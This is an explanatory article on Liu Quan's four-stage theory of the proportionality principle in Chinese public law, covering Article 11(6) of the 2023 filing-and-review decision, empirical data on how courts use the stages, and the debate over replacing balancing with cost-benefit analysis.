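# Liu Quan's theory of the proportionality principle and its use in regulating AI

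## The proportionality principle in Chinese law and Liu Quan's work on it

Liu Quan (刘权) is a scholar of public law at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing. He works on the proportionality principle (比例原则), which requires a measure that restricts people to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its purpose. Judges and officials traditionally apply the principle in three stages. Liu thinks this version fails to ask whether the purpose itself is acceptable, and that its last stage lets whoever weighs the public gain against the private harm rely largely on intuition. He therefore adds a first stage that tests whether the purpose is legitimate, and brings cost-benefit analysis, the economists' method of estimating and comparing the gains and losses of the available options, into the last. His later work extends the principle to the handling of personal data and discusses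 the regulation of new digital industries, and arguments about AI can draw on this work.

### The three-stage test

Suppose a town bans dogs from all its parks to keep a playground free of dog mess. The first stage, suitability (适当性), requires the ban to help achieve its purpose, which it presumably does. The second, necessity (必要性), requires that no less harmful measure would achieve the purpose equally well. A fence around the playground probably would, and dog owners would keep their parks, so the ban fails at this stage. If no milder measure worked, the town would still have to show that a clean playground is worth what the dog owners lose. This third stage is balancing (均衡性), also called proportionality in the narrow sense. Yu Gaizhi (2023), in *比例原则刑法适用的限度*, an article on the principle's place in criminal law, defines the stages in much this way, and for balancing requires the public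 gain to be larger than the harm.

A milder measure counts only if it works equally well, and outside textbook examples it often achieves a little less or costs a little more. Many hard cases are therefore left to the balancing stage, which is also the vaguest.

The test grew out of German police law. Huang Xuexian and Yang Hong (2017), in *我国行政法中比例原则的理论研究与实践发展*, start the story in 1802, when a jurist named von Berg wrote in a police-law handbook that the police may use their powers only where necessary. A Prussian high court's Kreuzberg judgment of 1882 drew scholars to the subject, Otto Mayer wrote the limit into his treatise on administrative law in 1895, and in 1911 Fritz Fleiner supplied the line everybody remembers, that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. (Confucius had got there earlier. Johannes Rossi, in a chapter of Imparato, Pfersmann and Giorgini Pignatiello's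 *The Principle of Proportionality in Asia, Europe, and North America* (2026), sets Fleiner's line beside the old joke about taking an ox-cleaver to a chicken.)

These writers were thinking of officials. Parliament set the aim by statute, so the only question left was how harshly the police pursued it. On 11 June 1958, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the same test to legislators in the pharmacy judgment. The case concerned a Bavarian law that let the authorities refuse to license a new pharmacy where existing ones already served the area. The judges treated this as an interference with the freedom to carry on a trade, examined it for suitability, necessity and proportion, and struck the restriction down. Yu regards the judgment as the first detailed statement of the three stages.

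A later German case shows the necessity stage in its simplest form. The legislature had banned shops from selling certain sweets containing cocoa powder. Wang Xu (2024) recounts in *论比例原则在备案审查中的展开* that the Constitutional Court found a label stating the contents would achieve the same purpose.

German scholars had questioned the three-stage proportionality test before Liu proposed adding a stage. Huang and Yang report that Peter Lerche proposed in 1961 to keep only necessity and balancing, letting necessity absorb suitability, and that Lothar Hirschberg complained that suitability does little to stop serious intrusions on rights.

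### How the principle reached China

The principle came to China through books and lectures, well before any legislature adopted it by name. Rossi notes a common belief that its modern form arrived with the Japanese scholar Koichi Aoyagi, whose speech at China University of Political Science and Law appeared in a Chinese journal in 1988. Wang Jing (2017), in *比例原则在行政实践中的适用*, gives a broader account, in which Chinese universities revived administrative law in the 1980s, specialists translated German textbooks, and mainland scholars read a great deal of Taiwanese work, which leaned heavily on German law. From the mid-1990s, some textbook writers began to replace "reasonableness" with proportionality. Reasonableness is a looser standard of English origin, under which a decision fails only if no sensible person could have made it. By Wang Jing's count, most textbooks still treated proportionality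 as a part of reasonableness in 2017.

In 2004 the scholars got much of the principle into an official document when the State Council, China's central government, issued an outline on administration by law. Under the outline, officials' measures must be necessary and appropriate, and officials who can reach a goal in several ways should avoid those that damage people's rights. Wang Jing calls this the first fairly complete official wording of the principle. The outline is not a statute, but officials at every level had to study and follow it.

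Several Chinese laws and regulations contain parts of the proportionality principle without naming it. Under State Council rules of 1996, police must stop using batons and similar equipment once the offence has stopped. Under the Administrative Penalty Law of the same year, a penalty must match the facts and the social harm of the offence. The Emergency Response Law of 2007 requires officials who can choose between measures to take the one that best protects people's rights. The Administrative Coercion Law of 2011 forbids coercion where milder means would work, and forbids officials to cut off a household's water, power or heating to make somebody comply. Huang and Yang think the 2011 law comes closest to the full principle. These texts mostly require necessity. Balancing appears, if at all, as a duty to fit the penalty to the offence or the measure to the danger.

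Courts also apply the principle unevenly. Ma Chao and Yu Xiaohong (2022), in *行政审判中比例原则的适用*, analysed published administrative judgments statistically. They found that the stages have unequal influence on the outcome, and that whether a statute contains matching wording significantly affects which stage a judge chooses to apply. Wang Jing gives the likely reason, which is that Chinese judges look for a text to rely on and seldom overturn an official decision based on a principle alone.

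In this context, Chinese scholars most often cite the Huifeng Industrial case (汇丰实业案). Harbin's planning bureau had penalised the company over a building that hid the top of an old foreign-language bookshop and spoiled the view along Central Street. The bureau ordered the company to demolish more of the building than was blocking the view. A lower court reduced the penalty, the bureau appealed, and in 2000 the Supreme People's Court upheld the reduction.

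Huang and Yang match the reasoning to the three stages. The judges first asked whether the building blocked the bookshop and harmed the street's appearance, which tied the penalty to its purpose. They next held that the bureau had to pursue that purpose with the least injury to the company. Last, they accepted the lower court's version as balancing the measure against its aim. They never used the word "proportionality"; scholars applied it later. The reasoning also rests almost entirely on necessity, because little is left to balance once a smaller demolition protects the view just as well.

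Judges can weigh interests in the state's favour too. In the Liu Chunhong case of 2018, the Supreme People's Court found that a district government in Kunming had taken land by an unlawful procedure, but let the taking stand. The judges reasoned that annulling it would waste the resources already spent, damage the government's credibility and hurt third parties who had since acquired rights in the land. They could do this because the Administrative Litigation Law rules out annulment where it would seriously harm the public interest. Rossi takes the case as a sign that China has reshaped proportionality from a limit on state measures into a way of legitimising them. One land case is weak support for so broad a claim, and Huifeng is evidence against it, but Rossi is right that weighing interests does not inherently favour the private party.

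Most government measures never come before a judge, and Wang Jing thinks the principle matters more inside the administration than in court. Her clearest example is a fire at a Beijing internet café on 16 June 2002, which killed 24 people. The city shut every internet café and licensed none to reopen between June and September. Inspecting cafés for fire safety and closing the illegal ones were obvious milder steps. The blanket order hit licensed, fire-safe businesses as hard as illegal ones, and people who could get online only at the cafés lost access for months.

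By 2020 the principle was so popular that some scholars wanted to limit its use. Mei Yang (2020), in *比例原则的适用范围与限度*, complained that colleagues treated it as an almost all-purpose analytical tool and argued for returning it to administrative law, where it began.

### What Article 11(6) adds

Huifeng won a lighter penalty. If the fault had been in a regulation, the judges could not have annulled it, because Chinese courts do not review whether legislation complies with the Constitution, and China has no constitutional court. Judges may mention constitutional provisions in their reasoning but may not cite them as the legal basis of a judgment.

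The national legislature keeps that job for itself. Under the procedure known as filing and review (备案审查), the bodies that make regulations and other normative documents file them with the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, whose Legislative Affairs Commission examines them. Citizens can also propose a review. On 29 December 2023 the Standing Committee issued a decision on strengthening the procedure, and Article 11 of that decision lists six points for reviewers to concentrate on:

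1. whether the document conforms to the Constitution's provisions, principles and spirit;
2. whether it fits the Party leadership's major decisions and the direction of national reform;
3. whether its makers exceeded their powers, reducing people's rights or adding to their duties;
4. whether it violates higher-ranking law;
5. whether its makers broke the legal procedure;
6. whether the measures adopted and their purpose accord with the proportionality principle.

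The legislature now calls the proportionality principle by name, which earlier statutes had avoided, and applies it to rules as well as individual decisions. A reviewer who finds a regulation excessive can get it changed for everyone it covers, while a judge who finds a penalty excessive helps only the company penalized. Yan Dongfeng, one of the decision's main drafters, explained that the principle should make review more scientific and precise and its conclusions more persuasive.

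Because the list makes proportionality a separate item 6, it is unclear whether the principle also applies under items 1 and 4. Wang Xu argues that it has two roles. It is a general method that reviewers use within constitutional and legal review, where failure may mean that a document violates the Constitution or a statute. It is also a separate, less strict check for documents that touch no major constitutional or statutory interest. Official practice fits the first role. In a 2020 handbook, the Commission's review office had already described constitutional review in terms that follow the stages of proportionality, including an examination of purpose similar to the stage Liu adds.

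In the reported cases, the reviewers' reasoning is less consistent than the theory. When some localities raised fines for riders of unregistered non-motor vehicles well above the range in the national traffic law, the reviewers accepted the increase because the new vehicles were numerous, fast and unsafe. When a citizen objected that six provincial-level regulations burdened business by making employers pay the wages of staff on leave to nurse elderly parents, the reviewers weighed the two sides and favored the parents' welfare. They did no staged analysis of local rules on compulsory paternity testing. They said that family ties involve dignity, identity and privacy, and that local regulations should not contain such a rule. All these cases predate the 2023 decision, so they are evidence of how reviewers already reasoned but do not show what Article 11(6) has changed.

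Reviewers also exercise restraint. Under their published guidance, they correct a document as inappropriate only when the fault is obvious. Wang Xu describes how they consult the issuing body, send comments and ask it to amend its own text, with annulment available if that fails. He sees this as proper respect for lawmakers' discretion. Rossi considers the system closed because review stays inside the legislature and under the Party, and outsiders have few ways to compel action. They can both be right. Article 11(6) gives a person harmed by a regulation a recognised argument to use in a proposal for review, but it doesn't provide a hearing before a court that can annul the regulation.

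### Liu's career and writings

According to the Central University of Finance and Economics' profile *LIU Quan* (2016), Liu held a visiting post at the University of Hamburg in 2012–2013 and received a doctorate from Peking University in 2014. Liu has taught at the Central University of Finance and Economics since July 2014. He was a lecturer there in 2017 and an associate professor by September 2021, and he has directed its Department of Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Law. Both halves of his theory appear in his early publications, which include translations of German and English work on proportionality and a 2015 article on cost-benefit analysis in American regulation.

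His main writings on the principle took it stage by stage and then moved outwards:

- 2014: 《目的正当性与比例原则的重构》, on legitimate purpose and the rebuilding of the principle, in *China Legal Science*.
- 2016: two articles, one on the difficulties of applying the suitability stage and one on making the necessity stage more objective.
- 2017: Liu (2017), in *均衡性原则的具体化*, on balancing, where he proposes to calculate a ratio between the public benefit of the least harmful measure and the damage it does.
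- 2019: 《行政判决中比例原则的适用》, on how Chinese courts apply the principle in administrative judgments, again in *China Legal Science*.
- 2021: 《比例原则适用的争议与反思》, on the disputes over applying it.
- 2021: Liu (2021), in *论个人信息处理的合法、正当、必要原则*, on the rule that anyone handling personal information must do so lawfully, legitimately and only as far as necessary. He reads the last two requirements as proportionality at work in private law.
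- 2022: the monograph 《比例原则》 (Tsinghua University Press), which includes a history of the theory and a long treatment of private law. Wang Xu draws on it, and on the 2014 article, in working out how reviewers should read Article 11(6).
- 2022: Liu (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, on inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管), the Chinese policy of leaving new industries room to develop while guarding against serious risks. He wants trial schemes and tolerance for honest error, with stronger supervision to keep officials' flexibility within the law.

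## Liu's four stages and the dispute over judging purposes

Liu puts the test of legitimate purpose (目的正当性) first because the three-stage test takes the purpose as given. Suitability and necessity examine only the means, as Yu Gaizhi also points out, so a measure with a bad purpose can pass both.

Suppose the council that bans dogs from the town's parks really wants to make life unpleasant for a group of newcomers who keep dogs. The ban is suitable because it serves that aim, and it is also necessary if nothing milder would make the newcomers as unhappy. Only balancing could then rule out the ban, and by that stage the council will be citing the playground as its reason.

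The choice of purpose also affects the result at the later stages. The ban is unnecessary if the council wants a clean playground, because a fence will do, but it is the only option if the council says it wants parks without dogs. A judge who accepts whatever purpose the council states has more or less let the council decide the case. In his 2021 article on personal information, Liu writes that a proper purpose must be specific, explicit and reasonable. Requiring a specific purpose makes it harder for the council to redescribe its aim, and requiring a reasonable one rules out spite towards newcomers.

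Some foreign courts examined a law's purpose first long before Liu proposed doing so. Wang Xu points to the Canadian Supreme Court's 1986 Oakes judgment, under which a law that limits a basic right must have a pressing and substantial purpose. In 2001 Britain's House of Lords adopted a test that starts with whether the law's aim is important enough to justify limiting a basic right. German judges are less demanding and accept general purposes, such as national security or public order, that they can derive from the constitution.

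### Finding the real purpose

A council with an improper purpose will not state it in the ban, so reviewers have to look for it. Wang Xu, who cites Liu's 2014 article among the work in favour of a purpose stage, explains how they could do this in filing and review. They would read the background to the decision, the drafting materials and the record of the drafters' debates, and look for motives that the official explanation leaves out. Wang is worried about regulations that claim a respectable public purpose but that a ministry writes to benefit itself, or a province writes to benefit local firms. He would therefore require drafters to provide more facts and evidence.

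How hard the reviewers look would depend on the document. Wang Xu proposes three levels of review:

- **Lenient**, for ordinary provisions. Reviewers compare the purpose with the Constitution and higher-ranking law, and otherwise respect the lawmakers' choice.
- **Strict**, for provisions that carry out major Party reforms, change people's rights and duties or redistribute powers between state bodies. The same level applies to regulations that lawmakers make under special powers, where a higher law limits what the powers are for.
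- **Strictest**, for regulations under special powers that also contain one of those sensitive provisions. Here he would borrow the Canadian standard of a pressing and substantial purpose.

He suggests using opinion data, Party inspections and disciplinary investigations to uncover hidden aims behind the sensitive provisions. Reviewers inside the system may be able to get this material, but judges and citizens who propose a review mostly can't, so his method would be hard to use in court.

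### Suitability: how much help, and when

Once reviewers know a measure's purpose, they can assess its suitability. Scholars disagree about how much the measure must help to achieve that purpose. In *基本原则在行政裁判中的适用*, a study of ride-hailing court cases, Dong Yan requires the measure to be able to achieve its purpose. Wang Xu treats suitability as a matter of degree and accepts a measure that only promotes the purpose. Liu's 2021 wording, which refers to means that help to achieve the purpose, is closer to Wang's view.

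The milder reading is more practical, because few measures achieve their purpose completely. But nearly every measure helps a little, so few fail this stage. Wang Xu tries to make the test more demanding by considering practical conditions. China's Food Safety Law, for example, does not require small food workshops and street stalls to obtain a permit. Many of their operators have low or middling incomes, and lawmakers recognised that a universal permit rule would not work. He also counts it against a measure if it is too vague to enforce or has no consequences for people who ignore it.

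A measure may also work when lawmakers adopt it but stop working later. Wang Xu finds that in the reported cases, reviewers judge a measure by conditions at the time of review. For example, they concluded that the time had come to start abolishing "custody and education", a form of detention for sex workers and their clients, because the authorities were using it less every year and society had changed. Wang adds that such a finding should not apply retroactively to the day lawmakers adopted the measure.

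Provincial rules on filing and review include a similar ground. Yang Dengjie and Su Qiang (2023) studied these rules across 31 provinces, municipalities and autonomous regions in *On Balancing Benchmarks in Appropriateness Review*. One benchmark covers regulations that are no longer fit to continue because of a major change in circumstances, and they argue that reviewers should distinguish changes in policy from changes in the law.

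Judging by present conditions makes sense when deciding whether a rule should continue to apply. It would be unfair when a court reviews an official's decision years later, because the official had only the facts available at the time.

### Necessity: what counts as least harm

Liu's 2021 article defines necessity as least harm. Wang Xu, who refers readers to Liu's 2022 monograph for the history, says necessity once involved a looser weighing of costs and benefits. It came to mean least harm only after administrative legislation of the 1930s gave priority to protecting citizens' rights.

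Wang Xu wants reviewers to keep to that meaning. He argues that lawmakers should do the cost-benefit analysis when they draft. Reviewers supervise the result and can't recreate the drafters' data. His example is a national regulation on urban water supply that let the authorities penalise customers for unpaid bills. The Ministry of Justice saw no obvious conflict with higher law. The reviewers replied that an unpaid bill is in principle a breach of contract, which the authorities should handle by means other than administrative intervention. Penalties may well have been an efficient way to collect the money, but Wang Xu would not have accepted that as a justification.

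Liu decides which of two measures is milder by comparing how much of a protected interest each restricts, in what form and for how long. For example, closing a road during a jam is milder than closing it at fixed hours every day. The reviewers compared forms of restriction in local regulations on using government audits as the basis for paying builders on state-funded projects. A regulation could impose this basis outright, require the parties to include it in the tender documents or contract, or allow them to include it. The reviewers accepted only the last version because it left both sides a choice.

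These comparisons can conflict. A total ban for a week is milder in duration than a partial ban for a year but harsher in scope, and Wang Xu admits that the reviewer then has to make a subjective judgment.

Measures that differ in effectiveness are harder to compare. Wang Xu would let reviewers treat a milder measure as equally good if data, experience or studies show that it also serves the purpose, and if it does not noticeably raise public costs or damage another protected interest. Reviewers would exclude any measure that cannot achieve the purpose effectively, however mild it is.

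A problem remains when a less harmful measure works almost as well. Suppose the dog ban would remove all the mess from the playground and dog owners would lose 50 units of enjoyment, while a fence would remove 95% of the mess and they would lose 5 units. On a strict reading, the ban passes the necessity stage because the fence is less effective. But dog owners would then lose another 45 units of enjoyment so that the last 5% of the mess could be removed.

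The ratio in Liu's 2017 article on balancing does not settle this, because it applies to a means that has already passed as the least harmful. If the judge calculates it only for the ban, the judge never compares the ban with the fence. To include the fence, the judge has to either read "equally well" generously, as Wang Xu does, or consider alternatives that work almost as well at the balancing stage.

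### Whether purpose needs its own stage

In *合理、诚信抑或比例原则*, Yang Dengfeng (2021) objects that the principles of reasonableness and good faith in Chinese administrative law already cover improper purposes. Adding the same requirement to proportionality would place it under a third principle, which Yang likens to marrying one daughter to three families.

Yang also has a practical objection. Chinese courts can overturn an official decision for abuse of power or for obvious inappropriateness, and Yang wants to keep these two grounds distinct. An improper purpose naturally falls under abuse of power, and a disproportionate measure under obvious inappropriateness. Yang expects proportionality to replace reasonableness in China, as it is gradually doing in Britain, and would leave the judging of purposes to the principle of good faith. According to Yang, this also matches what Chinese courts do.

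Mei Yang excludes purposes from the test. Jiang Tao's (2026) proposal for criminal law, *比例原则的刑法学再造*, makes the judgment of purpose part of suitability and bases it on the legally protected interest that a criminal offence serves.

Wang Xu defends a separate stage for judging purposes in filing and review against three more objections. The first is that proportionality concerns the relation between means and ends, so it does not cover the choice of end. The second is that elected lawmakers may pursue any aim the constitution does not exclude. The third is that reviewers compare the worth of the competing interests at the balancing stage anyway, so an earlier verdict on the purpose would be pointless and might contradict the later one.

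His reply rests on China's Legislation Law, which often limits the aims lawmakers can choose. When the national legislature delegates power to the State Council or a special economic zone, it must state the purpose of the delegation, and it can annul a regulation that departs from that purpose. Special economic zones may also vary national rules, but must explain the variations when they file their regulations.

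His best argument comes from ethnic autonomous areas, whose congresses may make special regulations suited to the political, economic and cultural characteristics of the local ethnic groups. If a congress uses this power for an ordinary local matter, the regulation can be annulled even if it serves some other worthy aim, however large the benefit. Balancing therefore cannot fully replace a purpose stage, at least for this kind of regulation.

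Yang's complaint about duplication is partly right here. An autonomous congress that uses its special power to regulate ordinary local matters has exceeded that power, and reviewers must already check for this under Article 11 of the 2023 decision on filing and review. A purpose stage adds more when a province stays within its powers and announces a proper aim, but writes the regulation to protect local firms. Reviewers who checked only powers would probably miss this, and Article 11 does not list good faith among the things to check. Yang is mainly concerned with administrative decisions, which courts can already review for abuse of power, so the case for a separate purpose stage is stronger in filing and review than in court.

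### Zhai and Jin's method

Supporters of the purpose stage still need a way to tell legitimate purposes from illegitimate ones. Zhai Yi and Jin Longjun (2024), in *比例原则目的正当性审查方法新论*, attribute the dispute over the stage to the lack of a proper method. They say that some scholars simply copy how common-law judges identify improper purposes under the reasonableness standard, and that the results are subjective and incomplete.

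Zhai and Jin divide the purposes behind a measure into those that protect rights or interests and those that restrict them. The reviewer first compares whatever can be given a value. A purpose passes this part if the value protected is greater than the value restricted, a standard they take from the Kaldor–Hicks improvement in economics. A change is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. The reviewer then turns to the subjective content, which people settle through free and equal discussion. A purpose is legitimate only if it passes both parts.

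However, losses depend mostly on the means. A reviewer cannot estimate what dog owners will lose from a clean playground before knowing whether the town will build a fence or ban their dogs. If the reviewer estimates the losses from a ban, balancing has already begun. The method could also approve an aim outside an autonomous area's powers if its benefits exceeded its losses by enough.

Liu's 2017 article describes balancing as essentially an analysis of whether the purpose is necessary, which suggests a clearer division between the first and last stages. The first would decide whether lawmakers may pursue the aim at all, and the last whether the aim is worth the burden it imposes. Reviewers would still need a standard for the first decision. The Constitution and the Legislation Law supply much of that standard in filing and review, but the words "legitimate purpose" give little guidance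 to a judge who has only a broad notion of the public interest.

### What judges do with the stages

Ma and Yu give the best data on how judges use the test. They searched China's online database of judgments for first- and second-instance administrative cases in which the court's reasoning contains the words "proportionality principle". They found 619 judgments and kept 565 after removing duplicates and cases in which the judge had not used the principle to assess the facts. Six trained annotators recorded which stages each judge applied, with at least two readings of every judgment, and Ma and Yu settled the disagreements. Their search misses judges who apply the principle without naming it, as the Supreme People's Court did in Huifeng.

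| What the judge applied | Judgments | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | 3 | 2 |
| Necessity | 414 | 257 (62.1%) |
| Balancing | 165 | 54 (32.7%) |
| Proportionality with a national statute | 217 | 168 (77.4%) |
| Proportionality with lower-ranking rules only | 132 | 74 (56.1%) |
| Proportionality alone | 216 | 55 (25.5%) |

Hardly any judge works through the stages in order. In 97.5% of the cases, the judge applied either necessity or balancing but not both. In the other 14, the judge applied both, and the published counts imply that the plaintiff won every time. Fourteen cases are too few to prove much, and judges who have decided to overturn a decision may simply give more reasons.

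Ma and Yu had expected both necessity and balancing to help plaintiffs. They ran logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of winning, and controlled for the parties, the type of case and the year. Necessity was associated with plaintiffs winning and balancing with plaintiffs losing, both at p < 0.001. Because nearly every judge used one or the other, these two results are close to a single finding. Suitability had no significant effect, but with only three cases, a significant result was very unlikely.

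They also found that plaintiffs who raised proportionality themselves were more likely to lose. Judges they spoke to confirmed a likely reason, which is that judges are conservative about whether a decision was reasonable when the two sides hardly dispute that it was lawful.

Liu's 2019 study of administrative judgments offers one explanation for the gap between the necessity and balancing stages, which Ma and Yu report. Necessity depends largely on facts, which judges find easier to decide. Balancing requires a legal evaluation, so judges are more careful about it.

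Ma and Yu think this is partly right, but put more weight on legislation, which supports necessity far more often than balancing. A court in Jinhua, for example, quoted the old Administrative Penalty Law and then said that officials should choose the least harmful penalty. A court in Yueyang had no such provision to rely on when it weighed the interests in a dispute over a planning permit. It refused to declare the permit unlawful because doing so would do the public more harm.

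In Ma and Yu's statistical model, judges who cited a national statute were more likely to apply the necessity test and less likely to apply balancing, and this difference accounted for part of the plaintiffs' better results. The direction of causation is less certain, because Ma and Yu assume that judges look for legal support for a result they already have in mind, and a judge who wants to overturn a decision has good reason to find a statute.

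The sample also covers a small part of Chinese litigation. Xiao (2023), in *State-centric proportionality analysis in Chinese administrative litigation*, looked at two decades of cases and found that courts invoked proportionality in a negligible share of administrative judgments. Xiao argues that the courts reshaped the principle around the state's interests and that it has not noticeably improved their control of government.

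All this is discouraging for anyone who wants courts to add a fourth stage. Ma and Yu describe suitability as mainly a check on whether the administration's purpose is legitimate, so their three cases are the closest in the data to Liu's first stage. They suggest that judges avoid this check because questioning an agency's purpose raises the issue of how far the court's powers extend. Official policy has long encouraged "positive interaction" between courts and government, and some judges take that as a reason to hold back.

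However, the three cases do not show that judges ignore purposes. If Yang is right, judges deal with bad purposes as questions of good faith or abuse of power, and a search for "proportionality principle" would miss those judgments.

Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal has adopted the purpose stage. Zhou Ruiheng's *比例原則在香港特別行政區終審法院的適用* traces how the court moved from a two-step test to three steps and then four, and how it developed an account of what a legitimate aim is. In most cases, though, the court simply accepts the aim that the legislature or the government puts forward.

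Ma and Yu propose that the general part of a future administrative code set requirements for the purposes and means of official decisions. Courts' use of the necessity stage suggests that this would help, since judges are readier to apply a stage when a statute backs it. But judges would still have to tell a government that its aim was improper, which the Hong Kong court seldom does even though its test includes a stage for judging purposes. Reviewers in filing and review are better placed to do this, because they work for the national legislature and the Legislation Law already ties some regulations to particular purposes.

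## Whether cost-benefit analysis should refine balancing or replace proportionality

A measure with a legitimate purpose and no equally effective milder alternative must still pass balancing, where Liu thinks reviewers have too little guidance. In his 2017 article, he argues that they can abuse their discretion, that they measure the interests on each side poorly, and that they reason backward from the result they want.

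Suppose a city requires home-repair traders to get a licence before working because some have cheated customers. A judge could decide that customers' money matters more than traders' freedom, or the reverse, and the balancing test would not show either decision to be wrong. The judge may never learn how much fraud the licence prevents, or how much an honest plumber loses while waiting for one. A judge who already wants to uphold the rule can also describe the fraud as serious and the paperwork as modest.

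Plaintiffs do poorly at the balancing stage in Ma and Yu's data. This is consistent with this worry but does not prove it, because weak cases may be more likely to end up at that stage.

### Two remedies and Liu's combination

Liu sorts earlier attempts to make balancing more specific into two models. One is mathematical and takes the viewpoint of the person doing the weighing. The other takes the viewpoint of the parties, who discuss the questions of fact.

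The best-known mathematical tool in this field is the Weight Formula of the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. Alexy treats rights and public interests as principles that the law should realise as far as possible. When two of them conflict, the judge grades three things for each: how severely the decision would affect it (I), how important it is in the abstract (W), and how reliable the factual assumptions are (R). The judge then divides one side by the other:

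(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The first principle takes precedence if the result is above 1. On Alexy's simplest scale, a light effect scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. If the licence seriously restricts the traders' freedom (4) and dropping it would moderately harm customers (2), the result is 2, all else being equal, so the traders' freedom takes precedence.

Chang Jia-Yao (2023), in *ウェイト・フォーミュラーと台湾憲法解釈*, uses Interpretation No. 794, a decision of Taiwan's constitutional justices, to examine whether the formula could make constitutional interpretation less arbitrary and more transparent. The formula does make the steps visible. But the judge still chooses the 4 and the 2, and a judge who grades the traders' loss as moderate gets a tie.

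Discussion between the parties helps establish the facts behind such grades. Traders know how many working days an application takes, and the city knows how many complaints it receives. But they can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether preventing the fraud is worth the lost days.

Liu combines the two viewpoints. Once a means has passed as the least harmful, he uses cost-benefit analysis and a formula to calculate the ratio between the public benefit it promotes and the harm it does. The reviewer then applies a decision rule to judge whether the means is balanced, so the ratio informs the judgment but does not replace it. Zhai and Jin's later method for judging purposes makes a similar division between calculation and judgment.

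Liu also accepts that calculation has limits. He refers to them in the title of his 2021 article on using cost-benefit analysis to make proportionality more precise, 《比例原则的精确化及其限度》. Ye Huicheng (2025), in *比例原则的基本观念及其普遍化*, lists that article among the works that separate the two methods. So Liu wants cost-benefit analysis to inform the proportionality test, but does not treat the two as the same.

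### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. The city can make traders register, which prevents 60 units of fraud at a cost of 10, or require a licence before they start work, which prevents 65 units at a cost of 40.

| | Registration | Prior licensing | What licensing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Cost | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Net gain | 50 | 25 | −25 |
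| Benefit divided by cost | 6 | about 1.6 | about 0.17 |

Licensing passes a strict necessity test because registration, though much milder, is less effective. It also passes balancing if the reviewer only requires the benefit to exceed the cost. The city may therefore impose the licence, even though licensing adds only 5 units of benefit over registration for 30 more units of cost, and registration would produce twice the net benefit.

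As with the dog ban and the fence, Liu's ratio helps only if the reviewer calculates it for both measures. Licensing has a ratio of about 1.6, which looks high enough to justify the licence when considered alone but poor next to registration's 6. A reviewer who applies cost-benefit analysis fully would compare the two and select registration.

A reviewer could also arrive at registration by treating balancing as Liu does, as a test of whether the purpose is necessary, and applying it only to the extra fraud prevention. The city would then have to show that the last 5 units of fraud prevention are worth 30, which they aren't.

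Ratios can mislead when reviewers use them to rank options. If a warning leaflet prevented 12 units of fraud at a cost of 1, its ratio would be 12, the best of the three, but its net gain would be only 11. Choosing the leaflet for its ratio would leave most of the city's fraud in place. A ratio is better for checking whether a measure is worth having at all, while the choice between measures should depend on the net gain or on what each further step adds.

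The example also shows that rough numbers can be enough. If its cost stayed the same, licensing would have to prevent 90 units of fraud to match registration's net gain. A reviewer who doubts the estimate of 65 only has to decide whether the true figure could plausibly be as high as 90.

### Dai and Chang's case for replacing the test

If a full comparison of costs and benefits gives the better answer, reviewers could make that comparison and drop proportionality's stages. Dai Xin, of Peking University, and Chang Yun-chien, of Academia Sinica in Taiwan, argue for roughly this in *比例原則還是成本收益分析* (2018). They call proportionality at most an incomplete cost-benefit analysis, because it leaves out some costs and benefits that a decision-maker should consider. They also think its mechanical steps easily mislead lawyers.

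Chang and Dai (2021), in *The limited usefulness of the proportionality principle*, add that a measure which maximises welfare may fail the test as a result. The licensing example can illustrate this if we set registration aside and assume the city could instead send inspectors, who would also prevent 65 units of fraud. Inspection would cost traders only 5 but taxpayers 60. If the necessity stage counts only the harm to traders, licensing fails because inspection is milder and works equally well. Yet licensing has a net gain of 25, while inspection has none.

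Wang Xu would avoid this result, because he does not consider a milder measure equally good if it noticeably raises public costs. But a reviewer who adds up public costs at the necessity stage has already begun a small cost-benefit analysis. Wang otherwise resists such analysis, because he sees it as a calculation of efficiency, whereas he sees the search for the least harm as a normative judgment.

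Dai and Chang also attack Alexy's theory, which explains suitability through Pareto optimality, the economists' term for a situation in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In their 2018 article, they object that on this reading either no law can pass or every law can. If suitability requires that a law leave nobody worse off, the licence fails, and so does nearly every other law. If it rules out only laws that harm one interest and help none, nearly every law passes.

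They also object that the Weight Formula compares two principles and is little use for comparing two measures. In the registration example, the formula can show whether preventing fraud outweighs the traders' freedom, but the city is choosing between two ways of preventing fraud.

In *Cost-Benefit Reasoning Versus Proportionality* (2021), a rejoinder to their critics, Dai and Chang define their proposed replacement, cost-benefit analysis, broadly as a rational procedure that considers all the consequences, with or without numbers. They think numbers usually help, mainly because decision-makers using a common measure have to reveal how they value each thing, and others can then check and criticise those values. Listing every advantage and disadvantage first also counters people's tendency to notice only some of them.

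In 2018 Dai and Chang left proportionality a narrow role in limiting judges' discretion when they review legislation or official measures. They did not want lawmakers to use it to choose policies, officials to use it to weigh measures, or courts to apply it widely in civil disputes. This is close to the division of labour that Wang Xu wants between drafters and reviewers. In their rejoinder, Dai and Chang accept that constitutional courts perhaps should not repeat the lawmakers' calculation, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may not suit such courts. But they no longer think proportionality is the best tool even for constitutional courts, and want the courts to devise something better.

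Dai and Chang regard Liu's first stage, the test of legitimate purpose, as mostly superfluous in practice, and think that a stricter version would turn proportionality into a flat rule with no balancing. They are right about the stricter version, but some bad purposes should be ruled out without balancing. If councillors enjoy making life unpleasant for newcomers, an analyst who counts everybody's satisfaction has to enter their enjoyment as a benefit. Giving it a weight of zero would amount to applying a test of legitimate purpose.

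### The replies

Anne Peters, in *A plea for proportionality* (2021), answers that the stages require the state to justify interfering with a right, so the person who holds the right doesn't have to show that it is worth keeping. She argues that this protection disappears if reviewers go straight to adding up gains and losses. She concedes that empirical studies have found proportionality's results unpredictable, but expects cost-benefit analysis to be no more reliable. In her view, numbers would add only "sham-rationality", because a decision that people can contest needs reasons in ordinary language.

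Caviedes and Urbina (2021), by contrast, argue in *Cost-benefit analysis in rights adjudication* that the usual scholarly objections to proportionality also apply to cost-benefit analysis. For example, if nobody can say how much privacy equals how much safety, a judge cannot avoid the problem by changing methods.

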